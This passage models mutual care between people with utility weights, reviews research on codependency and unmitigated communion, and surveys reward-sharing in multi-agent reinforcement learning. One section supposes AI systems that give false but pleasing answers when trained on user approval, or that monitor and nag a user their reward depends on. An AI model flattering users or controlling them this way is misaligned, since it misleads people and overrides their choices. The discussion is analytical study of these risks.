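Kennaway thought it odd for Ruth's private welfare to count again in her own score because Sam enjoys it, and suggested that each person count only the other's private welfare, as in the care-weight formula near the beginning. Ruth's score is then U₁ + aV₁ and Sam's is V₁ + bU₁.

Another commenter showed that when both weights are positive and ab is below 1, the couple act the same way under either version. Counting full utility divides all of Ruth's scores by the same positive number, 1 − ab, which can't change their order. The same holds for gambles. Kennaway's version is more general, because it still works when both weights are large.

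A defender of full utility replied that it describes love better. He can be happy because his partner Maia is happy because he is happy, and he thought this happened only when she was around. This matters when Ruth is deciding whether to spend the evening with Sam at all. Suppose an evening alone is worth 14 to her, and she and Sam affect each other's happiness only when they are together. If she counts only Sam's private welfare, dinner at the Italian restaurant is worth 12 to her and she stays at home, but with the echo it is worth 18.75 and she goes out.

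The other side answered that "private welfare" means different things in the two versions. If we add the pleasure of sharing to Ruth's private welfare, Kennaway's equations give the same choices. That is correct, but her private welfare from a plate of pasta would then have to change with every companion. I would use Kennaway's version for choosing between dinners and keep the echo for choosing between companions.

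Kennaway also considered a compromise in which Ruth counts Sam's pleasure in her enjoyment of dinner, but the echo stops there. Her score is then (1 + ab)U₁ + aV₁. With both weights at 0.6, she scores burgers at 15.4 and Italian at 15.24, so she wants burgers again. The ab term increases the weight on her own welfare but not on Sam's. Kennaway was not sure there was a principled way to choose among the three versions, but the example suggests avoiding this one, because noticing that Sam loves her makes Ruth less considerate.

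The equivalence fails when a third person is involved. Suppose that Sam gives Ruth's full utility a weight of 0.6, and that Ruth and her sister Naomi give each other's a weight of 0.5. Together, the three equations imply that Sam acts as if he gave Ruth's private welfare a weight of 0.8 and Naomi's a weight of 0.4, though he might never have heard of Naomi. If he counted only Ruth's private welfare, he would give Naomi's no weight. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, use an example like this to argue that the solved equations can describe people as if they knew about relationships they don't know about.

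Decision analysts have had much the same argument. Bell and Keeney (2009) object that counting full utility counts some benefits twice, since a man gains from his own meal and again from his partner's pleasure at his enjoying it. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve the equations directly, without tracing each person's effect on the other step by step. This deals with the endless sum but doesn't fully answer the complaint about counting twice, which matters if a third party adds up people's full utilities to decide what is best for everyone. Simon and colleagues also argue that counting full utility respects the other person's preferences more accurately, because it doesn't restrict where that person's well-being comes from.

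Whichever version we use, we have to include everything that affects the other person. Simon and colleagues describe an example of Bergstrom's in which a couple consider a larger flat. Suppose Ruth and Sam would split the extra rent of 100 equally, each would get 40 from the extra space, and each gives the other a weight of ½. If Ruth counts her own enjoyment, half of Sam's and her own share of the rent, she gets 40 + 20 − 50 = 10 and wants the flat. Sam reasons the same way. But each has left out the other's rent. Each would privately lose 10, so when Ruth includes half of Sam's loss she gets −10 − 5 = −15. If they count each other's rent as well as enjoyment, they should take the flat only if their private gains from the extra space add up to more than the extra rent.

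### Ray and Vohra's theorem

Ray and Vohra proved that two people who care about each other but act separately can't get in each other's way if each person's utility depends only on their own action and on other people's utilities. What Sam does then matters to Ruth only because of how happy it leaves him or someone else she has feelings about.

Each combination of actions must also lead to exactly one set of utilities, and very large utilities must shrink when everyone recalculates them, so that feedback between people can't grow without limit. Both conditions must still hold for the rest of the group when we fix some people's utilities. Finally, a small change in one person's utility must not make another's jump.

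Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own action. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. The theorem covers any number of people, with any mix of love and hate among them.

In the simplest case, Ruth and Sam order separately, so Ruth's order affects only U₁ and Sam's affects only V₁. Since Ruth's utility is (U₁ + aV₁)/(1 − ab), she does best by maximising U₁, whatever Sam orders, and Sam likewise does best by maximising V₁. She has a burger, he has a sandwich, and at weights of 0.6 their full utilities are 21.25 and 18.75. Any other pair of orders would lower at least one person's private welfare and raise nobody's, so it would make both of them less happy.

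If they hate each other, a and b are negative, and Ruth would be glad to see Sam eat something he disliked. But they can't both gain by eating badly if the strengths of their hatred multiply to less than 1. Suppose Ruth gave up p of her private welfare and Sam gave up q. Ruth avoids an overall loss only if p is at most q times the strength of her hatred, and Sam avoids one only if q is at most p times the strength of his. With the product of the strengths below 1, both conditions can hold only if p and q are zero.

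Most of Ray and Vohra's proof deals with more complicated interactions between feelings and actions. For two people who love each other, it goes roughly as follows. Suppose the couple are in equilibrium, but some other pair of actions would make both happier. Neither can gain by switching alone, and Ray and Vohra show that this holds even if each assumes the other's happiness would stay the same. Now suppose both switch to the new actions but start at their old levels of happiness. When they recalculate how they feel, neither comes out happier than before. Since each is happier when the other is happier, recalculating again can't raise their happiness, and it eventually settles at or below the old levels. But we assumed that the new actions could make both happier. The same actions would then lead to two different sets of happiness levels, which the conditions rule out.

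Bergstrom's example of two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy, shows why these conditions matter. Each man's utility is the amount of whiskey he drinks, up to 1 unit, minus twice the other's utility. These equations have a single solution, but the effect of each man's utility on the other's grows with every round of feedback. In the only equilibrium neither man drinks and both get 0, although both would get ⅓ if both drank.

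Heifetz and colleagues found another proof for cases where utilities change smoothly. For two people with constant weights, it requires only that ab is below 1. They point out that Ray and Vohra's conditions require both weights to be smaller than 1 in size. For a couple who love each other, the difference between these conditions is mostly a matter of units. If we measure Sam's utility in units a third of the size, weights of 2 and ¼ become ⅔ and ¾. The new proof adds more when one person strongly loves someone who hates them. Then ab is negative, and the proof works however large ab is in size, even though the echo may swing back and forth without settling.

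### What the theorem leaves out

The original couple, who share one dinner, don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because Sam's choice directly affects what Ruth eats. Suppose each names a restaurant, and they go hungry, with a utility of 0, unless they name the same one. At weights of 0.6, both would be happier with Italian than with burgers. But if each expects the other to say burgers, both say burgers, and neither can do better by changing their answer alone. The prisoner's dilemma is outside the theorem for the same reason, since one player's defection directly harms the other. Ray and Vohra show that one can rewrite such games so that players seem to affect each other only through their utilities, but then some other condition of the theorem fails.

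When goods are scarce, one person's actions can also affect the other directly. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, an earlier paper by Bergstrom, introduced a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti and each other, and Heifetz and colleagues adapt the example. Each starts with one plate, and each one's private welfare from spaghetti is the square root of the amount they eat. Romeo gives Juliet's utility a weight of 2 and she gives his ¼, so ab is only ½. In a market where each can buy food only for themselves, both keep their own plate. Leaving money aside, Romeo's utility is then 6 and Juliet's is 2.5. If he kept about 0.3 of a plate and she had the other 1.7, his would be about 6.3 and hers about 2.9. Their love is moderate enough for the equations to work, but both would prefer a different outcome from the market's. Romeo could fix much of this by giving her some of his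 food. In larger groups, even gifts may not be enough, because several people who love the same person may each leave the giving to the others.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee fairness. If the best dinner Ruth can order gives her 10 and the best Sam can order gives him 1, the outcome is Pareto optimal even though Sam gets much less. The theorem is also about full utility, which includes how people feel about one another. To find out how good each person's own dinner is, we would have to look at private welfare separately.

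### Which kind of codependency?

People may mean any of four failures by codependency, and these equations best support one of them, the loss of one's own preferences. This happens only if both people give their own welfare no weight at all, so a designer could easily avoid it. People can't adjust their own weights so precisely, but they can state their preferences, such as what they would like to eat.

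The equations also allow exploitation. Take the lopsided weights from earlier, where Ruth weights Sam's happiness at 50 and Sam weights hers at 0.01. They eat sandwiches, which is Pareto optimal, and Ruth's private welfare is only 2. But her full utility is 604, about fifty times Sam's, so anyone who judged the relationship by full utility would conclude that it was very good for her.

She would also find it hard to leave. Even if leaving raised her private welfare from 2 to 10, she would stay if she expected Sam to lose more than 0.16, because her weight of 50 on Sam makes that loss count for more than the 8 she would gain. This would be true even if Sam gave her no weight at all.

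The equations treat Sam's tastes, and what he can do without Ruth, as fixed, so they give no evidence either way about an agent that changes what another person likes or makes that person dependent. To study those failures, we would need a model in which Ruth's actions this year change what Sam wants or needs next year.

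## People who put others' needs before their own

In the equations, a Ruth who weights Sam's happiness at 50 is extremely happy, but a therapist who met her would probably worry about her. Counsellors who worked with alcoholics called people like her "codependent", and the term came into general use before people had agreed on what it meant.

### From alcoholics' families to self-help books

Members of Alcoholics Anonymous had noticed that a drinker's family often helped to keep the drinking going. Suppose Sam drinks, and his spouse, Ruth, tells his employer that he has flu, pays his debts and explains to the children that he is tired. Each of these helps him today but removes a reason for him to stop. Counsellors called a spouse like Ruth a co-alcoholic. In the late 1970s, probably in Minnesota, they began to group alcoholism with other addictions as "chemical dependency", and to call the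 co-alcoholic a codependent.

During the 1980s people began to use the word "codependent" for those whose partners didn't drink. Melody Beattie, who had recovered from alcohol and drug addiction, popularised it in her self-help book *Codependent No More*. In October 1986, 30 people came to the first meeting of Co-Dependents Anonymous in Phoenix, Arizona, and by the end of that year there were 120 groups.

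Also in 1986, the psychiatrist Timmen Cermak proposed adding codependency to the personality disorders in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, American psychiatry's list of diagnoses. According to FindZebra's *Codependency*, he reasoned that a personality trait deserves a diagnosis when it is excessive and causes serious distress or impairment. His first criterion was about control rather than generosity, and described people who keep staking their self-esteem on controlling themselves and others, even when the consequences are bad.

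The manual's editors did not adopt the proposal. Psychiatrists were also arguing about a "self-defeating personality disorder" for the same edition. *Self-defeating personality disorder and DSM-III-R* describes how the drafters revised the disorder's criteria after opponents objected, trying to distinguish it from normal reactions to abuse. Codependency raises the same difficulty, because it can be hard to tell whether a wife who never says what she wants has a disordered personality or is reacting to a violent husband.

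### What the questionnaires measure

Codependency still has no agreed definition. *Co‐Dependency Revisited* (Molina, Taiwo and Grey, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found it described as a behavioural addiction, an affective disorder, a stable attitude, an adaptive response to trauma, and a stigmatising label for addicts' relatives. A common definition is a pattern of depending on others at the expense of one's own well-being. An estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the general population and up to 36 per cent of clinical groups are codependent, but these figures don't mean much without an agreed threshold.

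Researchers mostly measure codependency with questionnaires. The Spann–Fischer Codependency Scale has 16 statements, which people rate from 1 to 6. The Composite Codependency Scale has 19 statements in three groups, and *How do psychological characteristics of family members affected by substance use influence quality of life?* gives an example from each. One group concerns self-sacrifice ("I always put the needs of my family before my own needs"). Another concerns control, such as feeling that everything would fall apart without one's effort, and the third concerns feelings that build up without being expressed. These are quite different, since someone could sacrifice a great deal for her family while telling them exactly how she feels.

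Codependency scales also overlap with more general traits. *Psychological Characteristics of Children of Alcoholics* describes a study in which young adults with an alcoholic father scored somewhat higher on codependency than others. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable. A small link remained with traits such as denial and a feeling of having been let down. So a high score may mostly identify people who are often unhappy.

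### Is it an illness?

Some scales count ordinary care as a symptom. *Parental Psychological Profiles in Autism and Other Developmental Contexts* uses a "Child-specific Co-dependency Scale", which measures how far parents put a child's needs first and how responsible they feel for the child's emotions, behaviour and decisions. Any decent parent of a newborn should score high on both. Parents of a severely disabled child may have to keep up this level of care for decades, and calling it codependency does not show whether they could safely do less.

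Feminist critics object that the concept blames women for doing what society expects of them. They argue that telling wives to hold the household together, and then treating them for it when the husband drinks, moves the problem from him to her. Women made up 76 per cent of the participants in the studies that Molina and colleagues reviewed, although one, of 208 American social work students, found no difference between the sexes. In another, 32 Swedish parents of adults with drug or alcohol problems had mostly got the label from other people. They felt guilty, and were torn between supporting their children and setting limits.

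The main rival account treats codependent behaviour as an ordinary way of coping with the stress of a relative's addiction. On this view, Ruth checks Sam's pockets because he hides bottles in them. *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Codependency Among Wives of Alcohol Users* reports that many studies have found depression among such wives, but both accounts predict this, so the finding does little to distinguish them. Following couples after the drinker stops would be a better test. If Ruth's checking fades within a year or so, coping explains it better than personality does.

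These criticisms seem strong enough to justify keeping codependency out of the diagnostic manual. But excessive care for others could still be real, even if the best-known term for it is too broad. Many people recognise themselves in the description and seek help.

### Unmitigated communion

Psychologists have more thoroughly tested a narrower idea, unmitigated communion. In 1966 David Bakan distinguished agency, a concern with oneself as a separate individual, from communion, a concern with connection to others, and argued that each could do harm if the other didn't moderate it. Vicki Helgeson and Heidi Fritz developed this into a measurable trait. *The implications of unmitigated agency and unmitigated communion* (Helgeson and Fritz, 2000) defines unmitigated communion as a focus on others that excludes the self, which ordinary communion does not.

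Their questionnaire has nine statements, such as "I can't say no when someone asks me for help". People who score high on it also tend to score high on ordinary communion, with correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. (A correlation is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.) But ordinary communion usually has no relation to distress, whereas unmitigated communion often does. Jin (2012), in *Unmitigated communion and support providers' psychological wellbeing*, collected the evidence, including these results:

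| Participants | Number | Measure | Correlation with unmitigated communion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 69 | Depression | 0.46 |
| Adolescents | 69 | Judging oneself by others' opinions | 0.56 |
| Students | 92 | Depression | 0.36 |
| Students | 92 | Self-neglect, such as not speaking up | 0.33 |
| Women with rheumatoid arthritis | 127 | Distress | 0.46 |
| Heart patients | 65 | Depression | 0.28 |
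| Adolescents, half with diabetes | 263 | Depressive symptoms | 0.13 |
| Students | 97 | Depression | 0.04 |

The results vary a lot, and the last is close to zero. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in depression, so many people who score high are not depressed.

Fritz and Helgeson also studied overinvolvement, the tendency to take on other people's problems as one's own. They had 43 female students listen to a stranger, who was working with the researchers, describe a personal problem. Two days later, students with higher scores reported more intrusive thoughts about the problem (a correlation of 0.35). When 92 students listened to a friend instead, the correlation was 0.46.

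Overinvolvement can turn into control. In Helgeson's study of 56 men with heart disease and their wives, wives who scored higher on this trait were somewhat more protective than they needed to be and reminded their husbands more often how to look after themselves. They were also more distressed three months after their husbands' hospital stay. People with this trait often neglect their own health too. Higher-scoring heart patients took worse care of themselves, and higher-scoring adolescents with diabetes had poorer control of their blood sugar and more disturbed eating.

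Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish what causes what. Putting others first might make people depressed, but people who are already depressed and think little of themselves might also try to earn affection by helping. A sick husband could cause both the worry and the care. The questionnaire is also a problem because it asks whether people worry about others' problems and lose sleep when others are upset. Anxious people will agree with those statements regardless of how much they do for others. One diary study of 41 students hints at the timing, though it wasn't an experiment either. Unmitigated communion didn't predict a worse mood on the same day, but after a conflict it predicted a worse mood the next day.

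### When caring is good for the carer

Helping others often does the helper good. Jin cites studies in which people who gave moderate amounts of support or voluntary work had fewer depressive symptoms, while people overwhelmed by others' demands had worse mental health. The broadest evidence comes from *Communal Motivation and Well-Being in Interpersonal Relationships* (Le, Impett and colleagues, 2018), which combined 100 studies with 26,645 participants. It compared care for people in general, care for a particular person such as a partner or child, and unmitigated care. Personal well-being meant satisfaction with life and everyday good and bad feelings, and relationship well-being meant much the same satisfaction and feelings about the relationship.

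| Kind of care | Example of what the questionnaire asks | Correlation with carer's personal well-being | Correlation with carer's relationship well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Do you often go out of your way to help? | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| For a particular person | How large a cost would you bear to meet this person's need? | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Unmitigated | Are you unable to say no? | −0.06 | 0.12 |

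As the last row shows, people who neglect themselves for others are on average barely less happy than anyone else, and the difference vanished in analyses that also accounted for how caring the partner was. The studies of depression found more harm, perhaps because the trait brings more bad feelings without removing many good ones. Unmitigated care clearly lacks the benefit that goes with the other two kinds of care.

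Unmitigated care doesn't seem to do much for the recipient either. When one person's care was unmitigated, the other was slightly happier with the relationship but no happier in life, whereas ordinary care went with small gains in both. Judging a couple only by their satisfaction with each other would therefore miss part of the problem. Le and colleagues cite a similar pattern in negotiations, where people high in unmitigated communion gave up things they could have had and still felt good about the relationship.

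The questionnaires suggest that unhealthy carers don't simply sacrifice more than healthy ones. The questionnaire about a particular person covers how much people would give up for that person and how far they would travel to visit. It has no questions about whether they look after themselves, and high scores still go with higher well-being. The questionnaire on unmitigated communion is full of absolute statements. People who score high on it *always* put others first and find it *impossible* to meet their own needs when these conflict with someone else's. In terms of care weights, a large weight on another person looks compatible with a good life, as long as the carer's own needs still count for something and sometimes take priority.

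People high in unmitigated communion are also less willing to accept help. The questionnaire on general care, by contrast, includes statements about turning to others when in need and feeling hurt when others ignore that need. This may partly explain why general care protects people from resentment when they look after someone who is ill.

The motive for helping probably matters too. Helgeson and Fritz surveyed 554 students and found that those higher in unmitigated communion felt somewhat worse about themselves when someone turned down their help (a correlation of 0.20). A person who only wanted the other person to be all right shouldn't mind who helped. In *"Please Care about Me!" or "I am Pleased to Care about You!"*, Bassett and Aubé (2013) developed a questionnaire to separate self-sacrifice for one's own sake from self-sacrifice for the other's sake, and suggested that only some forms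 are harmful. *Healthy Selfishness and Pathological Altruism* started from the hypothesis that harmful altruism comes largely from a fear of rejection.

Some evidence comes from comparing the same people on different days, which rules out explanations based on stable personality. In *The costs and benefits of sexual communal motivation for couples coping with vulvodynia*, 95 women with a condition that causes chronic genital pain, and their partners, kept diaries for eight weeks. On days when a woman was more responsive than usual to her partner's sexual needs, both reported greater sexual satisfaction. A good day might also make people more responsive, so this doesn't show whether the responsiveness or the satisfaction came first.

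### What an artificial agent could share

An AI could easily lack a standard independent of other people's approval. People high in unmitigated communion tend to judge themselves by what others think of them, but they also have hunger, tiredness and opinions of their own to weigh against that. If developers trained an AI only on whether users liked its answers, the training objective would not penalize a false answer that users liked. The AI might still learn to value accuracy, since accurate answers often please people, but its training would not protect that motive when accurate answers displeased them.

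An AI system could also be unable to refuse requests. This could happen even in a system without feelings, if no other consideration ever outweighed a request. Developers can test for it by asking for things that would harm the user later or harm someone else now. To pass, the system must refuse even when it doesn't expect the user to approve of the refusal.

Control is a less obvious candidate. An agent whose reward depended on Sam's health would have a reason to monitor him, nag him and keep him away from the pub, just as the heart patients' worried wives reminded their husbands how to behave. The agent would have this reason even if it felt no worry.

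Other features, including fear of abandonment, shame, and the need to be needed, seem to require human feelings or something very like them. If a system always says yes, that is no reason to think it dreads being left. Developers could make an AI act as if it needed to be needed by rewarding it for keeping users coming back, but this behaviour would reflect its trained objective and wouldn't show that it was lonely.

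Without those feelings, an AI's condition is less painful, if it is painful at all, but also harder to notice. A person who can't say no eventually gets exhausted or resentful, and a friend may see it. An AI could give way to every request for years without any such sign. A therapist can help Ruth recover by asking what she would like for dinner, because she presumably still likes burgers. An AI may have no earlier preferences to recover, so its developers would have to give it reasons to refuse.

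Those grounds needn't be self-interested. In people, concern for oneself does much to limit care for others, and the studies can't separate its effect from that of independent judgment because people who have one usually have some of the other. A designer could try to separate them, for example by building an AI that puts no value on its own welfare but won't lie to Sam or help him hurt his sister. Research on human carers can't show whether that would be enough in a machine.

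## Learning agents that share rewards

Nobody can set how much a vole or a spouse cares about a partner, but engineers who train AI agents together can choose the number. The usual method is to train each agent on a mixture of its own reward and the other's:

mixed reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × other's reward

An agent with w at 0 is selfish, one with w at ½ counts both agents equally, and one with w at 1 works only for the other. A care weight leaves the agent's own welfare with a weight of 1. A mixture with weight w leads to the same choices as a care weight of w/(1 − w), so a w of ¼ corresponds to a care weight of ⅓. No care weight, however large, corresponds to a w of 1.

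### How much is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating lowers its own reward by c and raises its partner's by b. Its mixed reward therefore changes by

wb − (1 − w)c

whatever the partner does. This is positive, and cooperation pays, when

w > c/(b + c)

When b is 3 and c is 1, the threshold is one quarter. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same result by calculating that two players can keep up to three quarters of their own reward and still cooperate. Its players sign a contract and actually give each other the rest, whereas a mixed reward changes only what each agent learns to pursue. The agents behave the same way in both cases, but under the contract, a player who ends up doing all the work receives a share of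 the other's reward.

In larger groups, the threshold depends on who benefits. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schaefer, 2011) analyses a version in which each cooperator gives b to every other player. The threshold falls as the group grows, because one sacrifice helps more players. In a three-player game by Willis and colleagues, each cooperator instead gives a total of 3, split between the other two. Players must put two fifths of their weight on others rather than a quarter. If each cooperator gives all 3 to one neighbour, a quarter is enough again, provided that each player puts all of that weight on the neighbour it can help.

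The simple threshold also assumes that a player gives up the same amount by cooperating whatever the partner does. Suppose two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the player it betrays loses 2. With w at ⅓, a player who expects cooperation scores 4 by cooperating and about 2.7 by defecting. A player who expects defection scores about 0.3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Two equally caring agents could therefore settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) proves that both outcomes are also possible when players are unsure how altruistic their partners are, even if their beliefs about the general level of altruism are correct. Cooperation can then collapse because people doubt each other, even though they care as much as before.

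### Full weight against a selfish partner

When an agent with a w of 1 is paired with a selfish partner, again with b at 3 and c at 1, the agent cooperates in every round because this raises its partner's reward by 3. The partner always defects because cooperating would lower its own reward by 1.

| | Agent's own payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent's mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
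| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the agent cooperates | −1 | 3 | 3 |

After 100 rounds the agent has lost 100, its partner has gained 300, and the agent's reward signal adds up to 300, the maximum possible. The agent's reward signal is higher when its partner exploits it than when they both cooperate, so if it could influence its partner, it would have a reason to teach the partner to defect.

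Milder versions of the problem appear at weights well below 1. An exploited agent's mixed reward is 4w − 1, which is positive whenever w is above ¼. So any agent that this rule makes generous enough to cooperate will keep cooperating with a partner who never does, and would turn down a chance to leave for a payoff of 0. If w is above ¾, or b/(b + c) in general, the agent scores being exploited higher than mutual cooperation. Between ¼ and ¾ it scores mutual cooperation higher, so it has a reason to look for a partner who cooperates.

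This is the clearest formal example of exploitation because little else is wrong. The agent has definite preferences, unlike a couple who each want only what the other wants, and nobody has changed the partner's preferences. The problem shows only in the agent's own payoff. The pair's total of 2 looks good compared with the 0 they would get if both defected, though they could have had 4. A developer who tested the agent only with copies of itself would see them earn 2 each and might conclude that the agent worked well.

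Selection removed Dridi and Akçay's Other-regard animals, which were exploited in the same way. But a developer who kept the agents with the highest mixed reward would keep this exploited agent. Recording each agent's own payoff separately would be safer, even if training never uses it.

Even if a loss of 1 doesn't matter to a program that has no welfare, it would matter to a company whose purchasing program had come to count only the supplier's profits, because the company would lose money in every round.

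An outsider could also have trouble recognising such an agent, because an agent that liked the work might behave the same way. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study how an observer could infer agents' own rewards and their concern for others from their behaviour. They prove that watching a single group leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous, even if the observer already knows how altruistic each agent is. Watching the same agents in several groups can resolve the ambiguity, as long as their companions behave differently enough.

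### When the whole team gets one reward

If every agent receives the team's average reward, no agent can gain at the others' expense, so the social dilemma disappears. But each agent still has to learn which of its actions helped (the credit assignment problem), and a shared reward makes this harder. Suppose one of seven agents cleans for a minute, producing 3 extra apples. If the other six agents' harvest varies by 20 apples from minute to minute for unrelated reasons, the cleaner will need many attempts to discover that cleaning is worthwhile.

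Some agents then stop contributing. An idle agent gets reward whenever its teammates do well, so training may reinforce its idleness. If a teammate has already learned the job, a beginner's clumsy attempts to help may lower the team's score, and the beginner learns to keep out of the way. Engineers call such agents lazy. Unlike free-riders, who gain by leaving the work to others, lazy agents would often get more reward if they worked but have not learned this.

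Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much sharing is enough in versions of Cleanup and Harvest, the apple-gathering games in which Wang and colleagues evolved inner rewards. They trained seven agents to be selfish, then gradually reduced the share of its own reward that each agent kept and divided the rest equally among the other six. These are the average group totals over five runs:

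| Share of own reward kept | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Cooperation was about at its best when agents kept 0.29 of their own rewards in Harvest and 0.25 in Cleanup, and the small differences at lower shares could be chance. An equal split would leave each agent with only 0.14, so agents could count their own apples two or two and a half times as much as any other agent's and still cooperate fully. When the researchers trained new agents from a different starting point, these settings did better than a full team reward in both games. The researchers suggest that an agent with a larger stake in its own results learns more easily what its actions achieve and is less likely to become lazy, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

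Idleness is sometimes useful, though. Even after they had learned to share, the seven agents in Harvest collected less than a single agent did alone. They would all have received more reward if six had sat in an empty corner and left the harvesting to the seventh.

### Teammates with different rewards

A team can score higher when its members pursue something slightly different from the team's score. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, separate two jobs that a reward function usually does at once, judging how well the team has done and guiding what each agent does next. They kept the team's reward for judging. For guidance, each agent received

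team reward + β × novelty

where novelty is near 0 in a place the agent has just visited and near 1 in a place it hasn't visited for a long time. Each agent adjusted its own β as it went along, in whatever direction raised the team's score.

In one game, two agents had to gather food that kept appearing in different corridors and repair a shelter that broke down with a probability of 0.3 at every step. In most of 100 runs, the agents' values of β moved apart. One agent developed a positive β, which led it to explore and find food, while the other developed a slightly negative one, which kept it near the shelter. The pair scored much higher than two agents guided by the team reward alone, even though they used some of their computing time to adjust β. When Liu and colleagues added an action that let agents stay put, the food gatherers guided by the team reward wasted 1,113 moves on it in one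 setting, compared with 185 for those with their own β.

A second game had no natural roles because both agents had to corner the same prey. There, a learned reward again beat the team reward, but the pair did best when they were required to use the same β.

Giving the agents different individual rewards helps only because they can't plan perfectly. With the deepest planning that Liu and colleagues tried, agents guided by the team reward alone divided the work at least as well as agents with individual rewards. But real agents' planning is always limited, and then rewarding one agent for exploring or another for staying at home can serve the team better than having both pursue only the team's score. Both agents cared equally about the team, but their other rewards differed, which kept them from both doing the same job.

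### Adding fairness

Engineers borrowed most of their social rewards from psychology and economics. In early work that Willis and colleagues summarise, Peysakhovich and Lerer added the group's average reward to each agent's own. This helped agents reach the better outcome in a game where two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Social value orientation, from psychology, expresses the mixture of own and others' rewards as an angle, with 0° for selfishness and 45° for equal concern. The threshold of one quarter in the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to about 18°. McKee and colleagues found some evidence that groups trained with a different mixture for each agent shared rewards more equally than groups trained with the same mixture for all.

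In 2018, Hughes and colleagues used inequity aversion, which makes an agent lose reward both when it gets less than others and when it gets more. Suppose it loses β for every unit by which it is ahead. If it defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 3 and its partner gets −1, so it is 4 ahead and scores 3 − 4β. Cooperating scores 2, which is better when β is above ¼, the same threshold as before. Against a defector, however, it would lose 1 and end up 4 behind by cooperating, so it defects. Inequity aversion therefore protects the agent from exploitation even if it doesn't remember what its partner did earlier. However, two such agents can get stuck defecting if each expects the other to defect.

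Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, joined altruism and fairness in one formula. In the notation used here, an agent's reward is

[(1 − w) × own^ρ + w × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1 this is the ordinary mixture, and lowering ρ makes inequality more costly. In one experiment they set w at 0.7, which is very generous, and ρ at 0.2. The effect is large:

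| Own reward, other's reward | Score with ρ = 1 | Score with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 20 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 20, 0 | 6 | 0.05 |

With the ordinary mixture, this agent would rather get nothing and let the other get 20 than have both get 10, but with fairness added, it strongly prefers the equal split.

They tested this in Cleanup with two agents, whose attempts to clean failed half the time. The agents learned from their expected future rewards rather than from what they had already received. Wei and colleagues trained each type ten times:

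| Trained on | Runs in which both cleaned | Group reward per episode | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 | 120 | 0.34 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 | 180 | 0.06 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 2 | 140 | 0.60 |
| Altruism with fairness | 9 | 310 | 0.77 |

Equality is 1 when both agents get the same reward and 0 when one gets everything. In the second row, training on the average produced more reward than selfish training did, but in every run only one agent cleaned, and one of them ended up with nearly all the reward. Both agents were trained on the same average, so the unequal split didn't affect their training signal.

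Fairness may not explain all of the combined formula's advantage, because the inequity-averse agents looked back at past rewards while Wei's agents looked ahead. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs. The new agents also did best in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed.

Fairness also can't help an agent that gives its own reward no weight. If w is 1, that reward drops out of the formula, and the score is the other agent's reward, whatever ρ is. The experiments fit this. As Wei and colleagues made agents more altruistic, they cleaned more and shared the work more evenly, but when the agents became nearly selfless, both equality and shared labour collapsed.

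### Judging others by one's own rewards

All of these methods give each agent the others' exact rewards, which nobody can see outside a simulation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents without this information. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same predictions to what it observes of another agent, in effect estimating the reward it would get in the other's place. This is close to Millidge's by-product empathy, except that the programmers added a separate motive to care about the estimate.

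The researchers compared benevolent agents, which gain when others do well, with inequity-averse agents and agents that had a social value orientation. Each result comes from eight training runs that the researchers had not used to choose the settings. In one game, five agents were in a locked room, and at least three had to pull a lever at the same moment to open the door. Each agent that pulled lost 1, and opening the door gave 10 to every agent standing at it. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Among the agents that guessed others' rewards, the best reached the highest possible total of 17, as did agents that were told the true rewards.

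In Cleanup with five agents, benevolent agents that knew the true rewards collected the most apples, at 1,530 per episode. But the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest got nothing throughout. Inequity-averse agents that relied on their own guesses about the rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, so a developer who looked only at the total would choose the benevolent agents. However, the inequity-averse agents shared the benefits and the work almost equally, with each eating about a fifth of the apples and doing about a fifth of the cleaning.

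Surprisingly, inequity aversion worked worse when agents knew the true rewards. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that knew the true rewards stopped eating. Mohamed and colleagues avoided this by having each agent also estimate how well the other was likely to do in future. In Harvest, where agents can fine each other, inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards either nearly stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group's total fell to −1,935. A penalty for being behind protects an agent from exploitation, but it also gives the agent a reason to reduce others' rewards.

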